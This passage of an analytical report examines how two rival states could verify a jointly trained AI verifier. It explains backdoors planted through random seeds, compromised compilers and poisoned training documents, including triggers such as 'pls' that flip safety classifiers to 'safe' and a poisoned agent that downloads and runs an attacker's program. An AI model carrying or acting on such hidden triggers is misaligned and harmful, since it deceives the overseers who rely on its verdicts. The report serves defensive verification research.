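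*Lie Detector* (Wang, Liang and colleagues, 2025) uses disagreement between two models to search for a backdoor's trigger. A customer gives the same job to two independent companies, either of which might plant a backdoor. The customer's software searches for a small pattern that, when added to an input, drives a model strongly towards one output and makes the two models' internal responses as different as possible. To rule out patterns that also fool healthy models, the software fine-tunes both models on clean data. Fine-tuning weakens a planted backdoor, so the software flags a model if the pattern's success rate falls by more than 20 percentage points.

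Backdoors change a model's internal responses substantially, which helps the search. Wang and colleagues measured the similarity of these responses on a scale where 1 means that two models arrange a set of inputs in the same way. In the deepest layer they tested of a small image classifier, similarity was 0.87 for clean models and 0.43 for backdoored ones. In tests with 20 clean and 20 backdoored classifiers per attack, the method's detection rate was 97.5 to 100%, and its false alarm rate was at most 5%. For LLaVA, a model that handles both images and text, the detection rate was 90 to 95% and the false alarm rate reached 10%.

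These results assume that the companies don't know how the customer will test the models. Two states negotiating a treaty would both know the test and could design a backdoor around it.

A more basic problem is that the comparison works only if the two models differ. If both learned from the same poisoned data, they are likely to respond to the trigger in much the same way, so looking for disagreement will not reveal it. If their weights match bit for bit, the similarity is exactly 1 for every input, with or without the trigger. Wang and colleagues' method could still look for patterns that push one model strongly towards a single output, but this is ordinary backdoor detection, and the second model does not help. A trigger is also much easier to find if it is a patch in an image than if it is a string of twenty random letters in a file header.

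The states could keep the comparison useful by training on separately chosen data. But they would then have two different verifiers, and neither state could confirm how the other's was trained. If the verifiers gave different verdicts on the same evidence, each state would presumably trust its own.

### The claim that equality checks are impossible

Researchers turned to tolerances because they thought exact matches were impossible. Fang and colleagues wrote in 2022 that noise makes it impossible to reproduce each training step exactly, and Choi and colleagues called hardware noise irreducible. As recently as April 2026, Cesarano and Monperrus concluded in *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* that for trained models "output-equality verification is ruled out". They reasoned that a mismatch between hashes proves nothing because of the effects of scheduling, rounding and software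 choices described earlier.

That is a fair description of ordinary training software, but engineers can control all three. The rounding-log experiments had already produced identical weights on different types of GPU in 2024. Open-1B followed five months after the April paper, and *Hawkeye* also dates from 2026. Neither project has reported a second complete training run with matching weights, so the clearest counterexamples are still the small models of 2024. These show that equality checks on trained models are possible, but it is still uncertain whether states can afford them for a large model on two very different kinds of chip.

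Cesarano and Monperrus recommend hashing the steps that repeat exactly, such as data preparation, and having someone attest that the training itself followed the agreed procedure. Between rivals, the attestation would be the weak point because, as they note, an attacker who controls the signing system can produce valid records for a poisoned run.

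## Who picks the random seed: backdoors planted through randomness alone

Two states can get weights that match bit for bit and still share a compromised verifier. If one state chose the random numbers to plant a backdoor, the other would reproduce the backdoor when retraining and get the same hash. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves that this attack works on some simple models. The attacker runs the agreed algorithm on the agreed data and controls only the random numbers.

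"Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models" describes a hypothetical bank that hires a company to train a model for approving loans. The company delivers an accurate model but keeps a secret key that lets it turn any refusal into an approval by slightly changing the application. A host with such a key could similarly change the verifier's output from "violation" to "compliant".

A backdoor is undetectable if no efficient test can tell the backdoored model $\tilde h$ from an honest one $h$ noticeably better than by guessing. If a test $A$ outputs 1 when it suspects a backdoor, the definition requires

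$$\big|\Pr[A(h)=1]-\Pr[A(\tilde h)=1]\big| \le n^{-\omega(1)}$$

Here $n$ measures the size of the problem, and the right-hand side stands for a quantity that shrinks faster than $1/n$, $1/n^2$ or any other fixed power. "Efficient" means the test's running time grows no faster than some fixed power of $n$. Under black-box undetectability, the test can only give the model inputs and look at its outputs. Under white-box undetectability, it also gets every weight and the training data. *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features* (2026) points out that the white-box guarantee is strictly stronger, because anyone who has the weights can also run every black-box test.

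Goldwasser and colleagues showed how to give any model a backdoor that black-box testing can't detect. They add a circuit that checks whether part of the input is a valid digital signature, a string that only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can check. If the signature is valid, the circuit overrides the model's answer. Testers without the key can't produce a valid signature, so they will never find an input on which the backdoored model and the original differ. But because the attacker has to add the circuit to the model, an honest run of the agreed code would give different weights, and comparing hashes would reveal the change.

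### A sign flip hidden in random numbers

The white-box backdoor leaves nothing for the hashes to expose. It applies to random-feature models, which have one hidden layer of random weights that training never changes. Unit $i$ of that layer computes

$$\phi_i(x) = \cos\big(2\pi(g_i \cdot x + b_i)\big)$$

where $x$ is the input as a list of numbers, $g_i$ is a random list of the same length and $b_i$ is a random number. Training only decides how much weight each unit gets. The sign of the weighted sum is the model's answer.

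An honest trainer draws the entries of each $g_i$ from a bell curve. A dishonest one first picks a secret list $\omega$, made up mostly of zeros, and then draws every $g_i$ so that $g_i \cdot \omega$ is very close to a whole number $k_i$ plus a half. Adding $\omega$ to the input then turns every cosine by half a circle:

$$\phi_i(x+\omega) \approx \cos\big(2\pi(g_i \cdot x + b_i) + 2\pi k_i + \pi\big) = -\phi_i(x)$$

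Every term in the sum changes sign, so the answer does too, whatever the final layer has learned.

Plotted as points, the honest $g_i$ form a round cloud, while the doctored ones lie in thin parallel layers, which cryptographers call Gaussian pancakes. The layers show up only when somebody measures the points along the direction $\omega$, and finding that direction is as hard as certain problems about lattices. A lattice is a regular grid of points, here in many dimensions, and the problems are to find short steps between its points. The proof assumes that at least one of two such problems is hard even for a quantum computer. Publishing the random numbers doesn't help detect the tampering, because the doctored numbers pass every efficient test for honest ones.

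Goldwasser and colleagues built a similar backdoor for a more common type of network, one with a single hidden layer of ReLU units. It relies on the hardness of sparse PCA, the task of detecting a faint pattern that affects only a few of many measurements. The evidence that this is hard comes from the planted clique problem, which involves distinguishing a random network of acquaintances from one containing a hidden group who all know each other.

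Unlike these models, a language model normally has every layer changed by training, and Goldwasser and colleagues leave open whether a white-box backdoor could survive that. Anyone who sees an input before and after the change can also steal the key by subtracting one from the other. The key gives its holder little advantage anyway. According to Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, someone without the key can efficiently find input changes that work better than the key's.

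### Deeper networks

Bogdanov and colleagues extended the attack to deep networks whose first layer is a random matrix that training does not change. The attacker picks a secret pattern $z$ of +1s and −1s, then draws each row of the matrix so that its product with $z$ is almost zero. Adding $z$ to an input hardly changes the first layer's output, so the model gives nearly the same answer for both inputs. In one test, with 100 input values and 10 rows, multiplying $z$ by the matrix gave a vector of length 1.6 × 10⁻¹⁰. Without knowing $z$, the best of three search algorithms reached only 0.03.

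The theorem covers less extreme versions, in which even a tester with unlimited computing power has only a small chance of telling the matrix from one generated honestly. That chance shrinks as the first layer maps more input values to fewer outputs.

This backdoor would be less useful to a host than one that reverses a verdict. It lets somebody alter the input without changing the output, and the alteration has to follow a fixed random pattern. The proof also requires the later layers to keep different inputs apart, so it doesn't cover a network that narrows to a few outputs, which a verifier with two possible verdicts has to do.

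Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues (2026), in *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters*, studied models closer to those in everyday use. Their method hides a backdoor in ordinary image classifiers, including vision transformers, with a white-box guarantee that rests on sparse PCA. The trigger worked more than 93% of the time on one standard image set. But the attacker edits the weights after training, so a second honest training run would reveal the edit.

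| Backdoor | Models covered | What the attacker alters | Would the two states' weights match? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goldwasser and colleagues, signatures | Any | The model itself | No |
| Goldwasser and colleagues, random features | One hidden layer | Random numbers only | Yes |
| Bogdanov and colleagues | Deep networks with a fixed random first layer | Random numbers only | Yes |
| Choudhary and colleagues | Image classifiers | Weights, after training | No |

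Language models have received less attention. *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (Eggen, Reiestad and colleagues, 2026) describes earlier work that built cryptographic functions into a transformer language model but did not achieve full white-box undetectability. As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have shown how to plant a backdoor in a fully trained transformer through random numbers alone. This is somewhat reassuring, but researchers have already extended the attack from one layer to many in four years, and defending against it takes little effort.

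### The assumptions after the discoveries of 2026

Breaking the assumptions behind these proofs would help the two states by letting them test for this kind of backdoor. Several discoveries in the second half of 2026 were closely related to this subject.

In October, Anthropic and OpenAI disproved the exponential time hypothesis, and a simpler refutation followed a month later, as Cook (2026) describes in *An elementary refutation of ETH*. The hypothesis was that a standard logic problem takes exponential time to solve. The white-box proofs described above assume instead that lattice or clique problems have no polynomial-time solution, and the new algorithms are still far slower than polynomial time. *Conditional Subexponential Attacks on Structured Learning with Errors* (Smart, 2026), an exposition written largely by ChatGPT, derives a lattice attack from the refutation but disclaims any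 practical use.

On 30 November, Anthropic published a quantum algorithm for attacking lattices that have extra algebraic structure. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), a review by a panel of cryptographers, found no improvement in attacks on unstructured lattices and concluded that other findings in the same release strengthen the case for relying on them. The 2022 backdoor requires only that problems on general lattices be hard, so its assumption now looks slightly safer.

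A more direct threat came in August, when Daniel Simon, a cryptographer at Amazon Web Services, posted a draft claiming a fast quantum algorithm that would also solve general lattice problems. Within days, *Is Some Lattice-Based Post-Quantum Cryptography Broken?* (fprox, 2026) reported that critical errors seemed to keep the algorithm from working. The question wasn't fully settled by October, but *Quantum Security & PQC* (2026) notes that a competing no-go result still stood.

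The planted clique problem seems unaffected by the October result, which adds little because cryptographers have long known how to solve the problem in much less than exponential time, though more than polynomial time.

A particular backdoor could still contain a mistake. Olejnik and Naskrecki (2026), in *AI Grinding for Fun and Cryptanalysis*, used AI agents to break eight published cryptographic constructions, and in every case the flaw was in the construction, not the assumption it relied on. A state might be lucky enough to find such a flaw in its rival's backdoor, but it would do better to keep the rival from choosing the random numbers.

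### Drawing a seed that neither state controls

Goldwasser and colleagues suggest three remedies: the client supplies the random numbers, the trainer proves that it drew them properly, or several servers generate them together using a coin-flipping protocol, an idea from 1981. The first would only give the other state the power to plant a backdoor. The third works as long as at least one server is honest. This suits two rivals, since each can run one server and needs to trust only its own.

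For states A and B, the exchange could go like this.

1. Each state secretly draws 256 random bits, $r_A$ and $r_B$.
2. Each publishes a hash of its name and its number, $c_A = H(\text{A}, r_A)$ and $c_B = H(\text{B}, r_B)$. These are commitments: they hide the numbers but prevent either state from changing its own.
3. Once both hashes have arrived, the states reveal their numbers, and each checks the other's against its hash.
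4. Both compute the seed $s = r_A \oplus r_B$, which has a 1 wherever the two numbers differ and a 0 wherever they agree.

With four bits instead of 256, if A drew 1011 and B drew 0110, the seed would be 1101. For any number B picks, each possible seed corresponds to exactly one number from A. So if A's bits are random and B committed before seeing them, every seed is equally likely, however B chose its bits. A state that distrusts its computers can roll an ordinary die a hundred times instead, which gives about 258 bits of randomness.

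Without the names in the hashes, B could copy A's hash and publish it as its own. When A revealed $r_A$, B would reveal the same number, and the seed would be a string of zeros, which B could have prepared for in advance.

The numbers also have to be long and random. In November 2026, a cryptographer whom Anthropic had briefed on its lattice paper tweeted a hash of the title so that he could later prove he had known it. *Now It Can Be Told* (Aaronson, 2026) recounts that somebody used AI models to guess plausible titles until one matched the hash. A 32-bit secret would be just as weak, because a single GPU could hash all of the roughly four billion possibilities within seconds.

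### The state that reveals last

Suppose A reveals first. B can then compute the seed before revealing its own number, and if it dislikes the result, it can blame a technical fault and ask to start again. If one seed in a thousand suits B, a single draw gives it a 0.1% chance of getting one. Ten walkouts would give it eleven draws and raise the chance to

$$1 - 0.999^{11} \approx 1.1\%$$

Richard Cleve proved in 1986 that two parties who only exchange messages can't completely remove the advantage of quitting early. But they can make quitting nearly useless. B would have to train the verifier to find out how it would behave, which takes weeks or months, so a one-minute deadline leaves B almost nothing to judge by except the starting weights and the order of the data.

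The states can prevent even this by running the combined number through a long chain of hashes, each computed from the one before, and using the last as the seed. If the chain takes a day, B has to reveal its number long before it can know the seed. Extra computers wouldn't speed up the chain, because the steps have to happen in order, though a faster chip would help a little. Each state can check the result by running the chain itself, which takes very little computation compared to training. The treaty should also treat a failure to reveal as a breach, so that neither state can withhold its number to get another try.

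### How much a short seed limits the attack

In the proofs, the attacker chooses all the random numbers directly. In a real run, a fixed public generator like Open-1B's would produce them from a short seed. If A could pick only the seed, it would control just 256 bits.

The image model that Bogdanov and colleagues trained shows how little this is. Its first layer has 256 rows for 784 input values. Suppose that A has picked a pattern $z$ and wants its product with every row to be at most a fifth of the typical size. A random row meets this condition about 15.85% of the time, so the chance that all 256 do is

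$$0.1585^{256} \approx 10^{-205}$$

There are only about 10⁷⁷ seeds, so almost certainly none of them works for that pattern. A could instead take any seed and look for a pattern that suits it. There are about 10²³⁶ patterns, so an honest matrix has about 10³¹ suitable ones on average, but finding one is the problem the proof assumes is hard. A short seed therefore seems to block this attack, though nobody appears to have proved that it blocks every attack of this kind.

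It doesn't stop a state from searching for a seed that happens to favor it. Honest runs with different seeds give slightly different models, and perhaps one in a thousand would happen to clear a particular set of borderline records. If A alone proposed the seed, it could train a thousand verifiers and propose the seed that produced the one it preferred. This would take a lot of computation for a large model, but A might find ways to predict the result from smaller models with much less. The joint draw makes such a search pointless, because A has to commit to its number before it knows B's.

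The random number generator can also contain a backdoor. Goldwasser and colleagues mention Dual EC DRBG, a standard generator that turned out to have one. The states should build their generator from a widely studied hash or cipher, with no unexplained constants.

### Why the files come before the seed

The seed also determines the order of the training data. Researchers have found that someone who can only rearrange clean training examples can still influence what a model learns. Each update starts from the weights that the earlier ones left, so the same examples in a different order produce different updates.

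A joint seed takes this choice away from both states only if the shuffle is thorough. Open-1B's shuffle apparently keeps each file's documents together, so whoever sorts the documents into files still has some influence over which ones the model trains on close together. Two rivals should shuffle all the documents as a single set.

Drawing the seed before freezing the files would protect the states much less. A state that knew the seed could add a comma to one document, train the model, look at the result and try again. This would work as well as trying different seeds on a fixed dataset. The state could also work out when the model would train on each document, and write documents to suit the weights at that point. Code is just as risky, since a state could propose a harmless-looking change to the random number generator that made it turn the known seed into doctored numbers.

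So the states should draw the seed only after the freeze. They can include a hash of all the agreed files in their commitments, so that neither can later dispute which version it accepted. If the code or data changes after that, they must draw a new seed. This rule gives a state a reason to invent bugs to get a new seed, perhaps after weeks of watching how the model is turning out, so the treaty should allow a restart only for faults that both states can reproduce. If the states choose the post-training data after seeing the pretrained model, post-training needs its own freeze and seed.

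None of this helps against examples that plant a backdoor whatever the seed, as poisoned documents can.

### Catching a backdoor at the moment of use

A state that can't find a backdoor in the weights might still stop somebody from using it. One method from Goldwasser and colleagues adds random noise to the input many times and averages the model's outputs, which neutralizes a trigger that changes the input only slightly. The state has to know roughly how big that change could be, and a host that writes millions of pages of records could make a very large one.

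*Backdoor Defense, Learnability and Obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2025) studied the general question as a game. The attacker chooses a range of inputs and an honest model $f$. One input, $x^*$, is then drawn at random as the trigger. The attacker builds a second model, $f^*$, that gives a different answer on $x^*$ but agrees with $f$ on all except a fraction $\varepsilon$ of inputs. The defender receives either the honest model with a random input or the backdoored model with the trigger, and must say which.

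If the defender has unlimited computing power, its best guaranteed chance of winning is

$$\max\left(\tfrac{1}{2},\; 1 - \Theta(d\,\varepsilon)\right)$$

where $\Theta$ hides a constant factor. The VC dimension $d$ measures how flexible a type of model is: it is the largest number of inputs for which models of that type can produce every possible combination of answers. The defender wins by learning from the suspect model itself. It collects the model's answers on random inputs, nearly all of which are honest if the backdoor is rare, and uses them to predict the answer on the input in question. It repeats this with fresh samples and takes a majority vote. If the vote disagrees with the model, the defender raises the alarm.

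For neural networks, $d$ is typically at least about as large as the number of weights. With 1.6 billion weights, the defence would work only against a trigger that affected far fewer than one input in a billion. A trigger made of twenty random letters is easily rare enough.

But the method could require an infeasible amount of computing. Christiano and colleagues proved that an efficient defence exists for any type of model that an algorithm can learn efficiently from examples. They also proved, under cryptographic assumptions, that none exists for computer circuits in general. Neural networks can reproduce the behaviour of any such circuit, so no efficient defence can protect every neural network. Networks produced by ordinary training might be easier to defend, but nobody has shown this for a language model.

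The game also assumes that the trigger is chosen at random. Christiano and colleagues note that hiding the backdoor would be too easy if the attacker could choose the trigger. A host planning to cheat an inspection would choose its own trigger.

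## Agreed code and untrusted compilers: Thompson's attack and Wheeler's check

A jointly drawn seed keeps either state from planting a backdoor through the random numbers, but a backdoor in the agreed code would affect both runs equally, so the hashes would still match.

Each state can read the source code before agreeing to it, but chips run a compiler's translation of that code. A compromised compiler can add instructions that don't appear in the source.

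### A compiler that hides its own backdoor

Ken Thompson, one of the creators of the Unix operating system, explained how to build such a compiler in *Reflections on Trusting Trust* (1984). The paper is the printed version of a lecture he gave in October 1983, according to *Running the “Reflections on Trusting Trust” Compiler* (2023).

Thompson began by changing the compiler for C, the language of most Unix programs, so that it recognised the source code of the Unix login program. Whenever it compiled that program, it added instructions to accept either the user's real password or one that Thompson knew. The login program's source still looked clean, but anyone who read the compiler's source would notice the change.

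He then hid the change in the compiler too. A C compiler is usually written in C, so programmers compile each new version with the previous one. Thompson added a second trap that recognised the compiler's own source and inserted both traps into the new compiler. After compiling this version once and installing it, he could delete both traps from the source. Anyone who then compiled the clean source with the installed compiler would get another compromised compiler.

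A program can retain something that its source no longer contains. A harmless example is C's `\v`, which stands for the vertical tab, character number 11. To add `\v` to the compiler, a programmer writes 11 into the compiler's source, compiles it once and installs the result. The programmer can then replace the 11 with `\v`, because the installed compiler translates `\v` to 11. Every later version does the same, although the number no longer appears in the source.

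Wheeler (2010), in *Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling*, recounts that Thompson used the attack successfully on another group at Bell Labs, and nobody there ever detected it. Thompson had also altered the disassembler, which displays a program's machine instructions, to hide the added code. Wheeler thinks one knowledgeable person could write such an attack in their spare time, and notes that a government could assign hundreds of experts to it for decades.

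Against a verifier, the compromised compiler would look for the agreed training code instead of a login program.

### Compiling the compiler twice

Wheeler developed a check called diverse double-compiling from an idea that Henry Spencer posted in 1998. The check uses a second compiler, $Y$, with a different origin. Let $X$ be the suspect compiler and $p$ the source code that supposedly produced it. Let $c(p, Y)$ be the file that $Y$ produces when it compiles $p$.

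1. **Check that the build is repeatable.** Compile $p$ with $X$. The result should be identical to $X$. This doesn't clear $X$, because a compromised compiler can reproduce itself too, but a failure means that something in the process varies and needs fixing first.
2. **Compile the source with the second compiler.** This gives a new compiler, $Z = c(p, Y)$. Its bits normally differ from those of $X$, because $Y$ chooses different machine instructions, but it should behave in the same way.
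3. **Compile the source again with the result.** This gives $c(p, Z)$.
4. **Compare this file with the suspect compiler**, bit for bit:

$$c\big(p,\, c(p, Y)\big) = X$$

If $X$ contains no trap, $X$ and $Z$ are two translations of $p$, so they should produce the same output from the same input. Given $p$, $X$ produces a copy of itself, so $Z$ should produce a copy of $X$ too. But if $X$ contains a trap that isn't in $p$, neither $Z$ nor the file it produces has the trap, so that file doesn't match $X$. $X$ can't interfere because it doesn't run in steps 2 and 3.

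Wheeler demonstrated the method on the Tiny C Compiler, using the much larger GCC as the second compiler. He chose the Tiny C Compiler for being small, but GCC still couldn't compile the oldest version until he removed some inconsistent declarations, and the Tiny C Compiler's handling of 8-bit values and high-precision constants caused further problems. A failed comparison therefore doesn't prove sabotage, because a bug in either compiler or a time stamp in the output can also cause one.

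### What the second compiler has to be like

The second compiler can be slow or even malicious, as long as it has no trap that affects this check. It must also interpret the source the same way as the suspect compiler, including any non-standard language features. The suspect compiler must be deterministic, and both builds need the same settings. The machines and the file-comparison program must also be free of relevant traps.

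Wheeler suggests several ways to gain confidence in the second compiler. Ideally, nobody has ever compiled it with the suspect one, which could have passed on its trap. An old compiler from protected original media is a good choice, since its developers are unlikely to have planted a trap for a program that didn't exist yet. A team could also write a new compiler, which may not be too hard because it only has to compile one program and can be slow. Wheeler's dissertation, *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling* (2010), adds that a compiler with a mathematical proof of correctness could serve as the second compiler, even if it lacked the optimizations needed for everyday use.

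This suits two rivals because they don't have to agree on a second compiler. Each can choose or write its own in secret and run the check at home. To fool both, a saboteur would have to compromise the suspect compiler and two others whose identity it might not know.

A successful check shows only that the compiler matches its source. If the source contains a trap, the compiler does too, so someone still has to read the source. Wheeler warns that an attacker could put a self-copying trap into one version of the source and remove it from the next. Someone who read only the latest source would miss it. The states should therefore run the check on the exact version of the compiler they plan to use.

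### From compilers to training runs

Suppose the United States builds the training program with NVIDIA's compiler for NVIDIA chips, and China builds it with Huawei's compiler for Ascend chips. The two programs will use different machine instructions, but they should produce the same weights if the agreed code fixes every detail of the arithmetic, since chips otherwise round sums differently. Wheeler's dissertation gives a simpler example, in which two C compilers are given a program that prints the result of 2 + 2. The compilers will almost certainly produce different files, but both files must print the same answer.

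Comparing the weights also tests everything the two countries built separately. A trap in only one country's compiler, libraries or chips would change that country's weights, and the hashes would not match. The states could then find the step where the runs diverged and replay it.

A library that both countries use gets no such test. Open-1B's replay program runs on chips from several makers, but it relies on Gensyn's proprietary RepOps library on all of them. A trap in the library's source could work the same way on every chip and leave the hashes matching.

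Some shared code is easy to overlook. NVIDIA, AMD and Huawei all build their compilers on LLVM, an open-source project, so a trap in LLVM could reach both sides. GCC can compile LLVM, so the states could use Wheeler's method to check LLVM. A compromised hashing program could print the expected hash whatever the weights were, so each state should write its own. This is easy because SHA-256 is a short public standard.

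This conflicts with the usual advice for getting two runs to match, which is to freeze one set of supporting software and install it on both sides. Sharing every layer makes a match much easier to get, but the match then provides no evidence against a trap in any layer. As a compromise, both states could train on the common software and then replay the run on separately built software. They would have to replay every step, not just a sample.

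### The layers under a training run

Cesarano and Monperrus name six layers of software that a training run depends on: a training framework such as PyTorch, the NCCL communication library, NVIDIA's CUDA runtime, the GPU driver, the container image (a bundle of software in which the run starts) and the Linux kernel. Adding the compilers and the chips' firmware (built-in software) makes eight.

These layers contain a great deal of code. Cesarano and Monperrus measured a typical set of 48 open-source AI projects and found that it drew in 11,508 packages and about 392 million lines of code. Nearly four-fifths of that code is in the projects' dependencies. The set covers data collection and running finished models as well as training, so a training stack alone would be smaller. At 1,000 lines an hour, one person would need almost 200 working years to read all 392 million lines. Two governments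 could hire enough people to do that, but readers at that speed would probably miss a carefully disguised trap.

Attackers already target this kind of software. Early in 2026, they compromised a package used to release LiteLLM, which connects programs to language models, and published a version of LiteLLM that stole passwords and keys. Digital signatures don't prevent this if the attackers control the build system.

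Reproducible builds offer better protection. A build is reproducible if anyone who compiles the same source in the same environment gets an identical file. A state can then confirm that a file it downloaded came from the published source, provided that its own compiler is clean. *Bits from the release team* (May 2026) announced that Debian, a widely used version of Linux, must ship reproducible packages. Debian's software now blocks new packages that fail this test and existing ones that stop passing it. In a follow-up message, *Re: bits from the release team*, Gevers (2026) conceded that there would be exceptions but hoped their number would fall.

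No published survey appears to grade all eight layers, but a rough assessment is possible.

| Layer | Is the source public? | Can a state rebuild it and get an identical file? |
|---|---|---|
| Linux kernel | Yes | Debian's rule applies to its version, with possible exceptions |
| Standard compilers (GCC, LLVM) | Yes | Debian's rule applies to its versions, with possible exceptions |
| PyTorch | Yes | No comparable rule for the usual GPU version |
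| NCCL | Yes | No comparable rule for NVIDIA's release |
| CUDA runtime and mathematical libraries | Mostly not | No |
| GPU driver | Partly | Not as a whole |
| Container image | Depends on the contents | Only if every part is reproducible |
| Chip firmware | Mostly not | No |

The weakest layers come from the chipmaker. If the two states used different makers' chips, these layers would differ, and a trap in one maker's software would cause a mismatch. If both used NVIDIA chips, they would share the layers that are hardest for them to inspect. NVIDIA could let both states examine the source code privately, and Wheeler notes that double-compiling works on secret source code too. Firmware would remain the hardest part to check. Thompson warned that traps become harder to detect closer to the hardware, and that one in a chip's microcode would be "almost impossible to detect".

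### Keeping the training code simple

Clean compilers don't help if the agreed code is malicious. Baker and colleagues warn that somebody could write training code that produces weights chosen in advance. They were considering the harder case of a state that has to check a rival's secret code, but their remedies also apply when both sides can read the code.

One remedy is to insist that the code follow the standard structure of training:

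$$g_i = \nabla_W L\big(f_{W_i}(X_i)\big), \qquad W_{i+1} = W_i + u(g_1, \dots, g_i)$$

Here $f_{W_i}$ is the model with its current weights, $X_i$ is a batch of examples, $L$ measures the error, and $g_i$ is the gradient. The update rule $u$ turns the gradients so far into a change in the weights. Each part runs in isolation and receives only the inputs it needs, so the update rule has no access to the training examples. Baker and colleagues suggest limiting it to 10,000 characters of Python, or a few pages. The states can test the gradient code by substituting another version they know to be correct. Their reviewers can then concentrate on the part that runs the model and measures its error.

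Fast GPU code tends to be long and hard to read. Baker and colleagues suggest that a developer might have to submit two versions, one for checking and one for speed. Two states could do the same and treat the slow, readable version as the official definition of the training. If the arithmetic were fully specified, the slow version could replay any step of the fast one and should produce exactly the same bits.

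Baker and colleagues also propose having a capable AI model search the code for malicious features. Each state could use its own model, so neither would have to trust the other's. This would be a useful extra check, but a model, like a person, can miss malicious features that are well disguised.

### Proofs about compiled code

Formal verification can give a stronger guarantee. It is a mathematical proof that a program meets a written specification for every permitted input, with a computer checking each step. It used to take too much work for most software. *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026) puts the proof of CompCert, a C compiler, at about three person-years, and the proof of seL4, an operating-system kernel, at about 20 person-years and 200,000 lines.

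AI has made such proofs far easier to produce. Anthropic announced in *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (October 2026) that its model Claude had proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries in a project with the company Theorem. The proofs run to 180 million lines, according to Smith's *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (2026). Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues reported in *AlphaProof Code* (November 2026) that Google DeepMind's AI agents had proved key security properties of the library behind the Signal messaging app.

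Both projects proved properties of compiled code, so their proofs cover anything the compiler added, as it does in Thompson's attack. A proof about the source would have to assume that the compiler translates it faithfully. Leip (2026) writes in *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* that one reason to work on machine code is that the proof no longer depends on the compiler being free of bugs.

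It also doesn't matter who wrote the proof. China could accept one from an American company's model, because it could check every step with its own software. People would have to read only the specification and the description of how the processor behaves. For Signal, the proof was 6.5 million lines long, but these came to about 26,000 lines, which two teams of experts could read carefully.

None of this work covers GPU code or a training program. The Claude proofs show that the compiled programs don't crash or misuse memory, and EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that they apply to 239 specific entry points, inputs under 64 megabytes and a simplified model of the machine. A program that plants a backdoor can run without crashing, so the two states would need to prove a much stronger property, that the program computes exactly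 the agreed training steps and nothing else.

Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, argue that as proofs get easier to produce, the hard part becomes deciding what to prove. The states would already have most of the specification such a proof would need, because to get matching weights on different chips they have to write down the order and rounding of every operation.

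## Poisoned documents in an agreed training corpus

Trustworthy code ensures that both states train on exactly the data they agreed on, but it can't help if the data itself contains a trap. In data poisoning, someone places examples in the training data in order to plant a behaviour in the model. Suppose one state gets a few hundred such documents into the corpus before the freeze, turning $D$ into $D^*$. Both states then honestly compute

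$$W_A = T(D^*, C, s) = W_B$$

so they get the same backdoor and the same hash. Replaying steps doesn't help either. A step that used a poisoned document gives the recorded result every time, because the states agreed to train on that document.

### What a trigger would be worth to the host

Poisoned documents could train the verifier to answer "compliant" whenever the evidence contains a certain phrase. A host that knows the phrase could then add it to a weapons laboratory's records and pass the inspection. The inspector never sees the records, so it could not notice the phrase.

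*ToxScreen* (Hughes, Xing and colleagues, 2026) presents about 800 backdoored language models, including some that classify messages as "safe" or "unsafe". Adding the word "pls" to a harmful message makes these classifiers label it safe. Poison made up 10% of the fine-tuning examples for most of the 800 models, so the experiment shows that poisoned training data can cause this error, but not that a much smaller share of poison would be enough.

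The trigger could be something ordinary that would appear in the host's records anyway, such as a building's name or a form number. An inspector could also plant a trigger to accuse the host falsely.

### How 250 documents can be enough

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested the earlier assumption that an attacker must control a fixed share of the training data, which would make large models hard to poison. They trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion weights, on 6 billion to 260 billion tokens. Each training set contained 100, 250 or 500 randomly placed poisoned documents, meant to teach the model to produce gibberish after a trigger.

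Souly and colleagues poisoned training data to make models produce garbled text after a trigger. The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size, even though the largest models read more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training tokens for the 13-billion-weight model. Souly and colleagues measured success by the rise in perplexity, which is higher the less predictable a text is. A rise of 50 after the trigger meant noticeably garbled output, and the successful attacks produced rises above 200.

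Open-1B's corpus has about 332 million documents, so 250 would be

$$\frac{250}{332{,}200{,}000} \approx 0.000075\%$$

or one in 1.3 million. Open-1B's run got through only 89% of its corpus, so an attacker would want to plant about 280 to have 250 of them read.

In fine-tuning, too, the number of poisoned examples mattered more than their share of the dataset. When Souly and colleagues taught GPT-3.5 Turbo to switch from English to German after a trigger, they needed between 50 and 90 poisoned examples to reach a success rate above 80%, whether the dataset had 1,000 examples or 100,000.

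Gibberish is about the simplest behaviour to plant, and it would be useless to a host, since the inspection machine can output only two verdicts. Souly and colleagues didn't pretrain models above 13 billion weights or test behaviours as specific as a false verdict. They also didn't test whether a backdoor would survive realistic post-training, but in a small trial they trained the poisoned GPT-3.5 Turbo further on German questions with English answers. A hundred examples cut the backdoor's success rate to below 30%, and similar training cut it almost to zero in a smaller open model.

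### Backdoors that outlast post-training

The results of a later experiment were less reassuring. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion weights on 100 billion tokens of web text, 0.1% of which was poison. They then used only clean data to train each model to act as an agent that types commands into a computer. The poison was meant to plant a backdoor that would make the agent download and run a program from the attacker's web address.

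The experiments compared two triggers. One was a string of rare characters that an attacker would have to place where the agent would read it. The other was any file path containing the word "anthropic", which a user's own request might include. The experiments also compared two kinds of poison: sample conversations in which the agent obeys the trigger, and ordinary prose that states the link between trigger and command as a fact. Prose worked far better and is harder to filter out.

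The table shows how often the prose version worked at least once in 32 attempts, averaged over three seeds.

| Trigger and model size | After pretraining | After fine-tuning | After preference training | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
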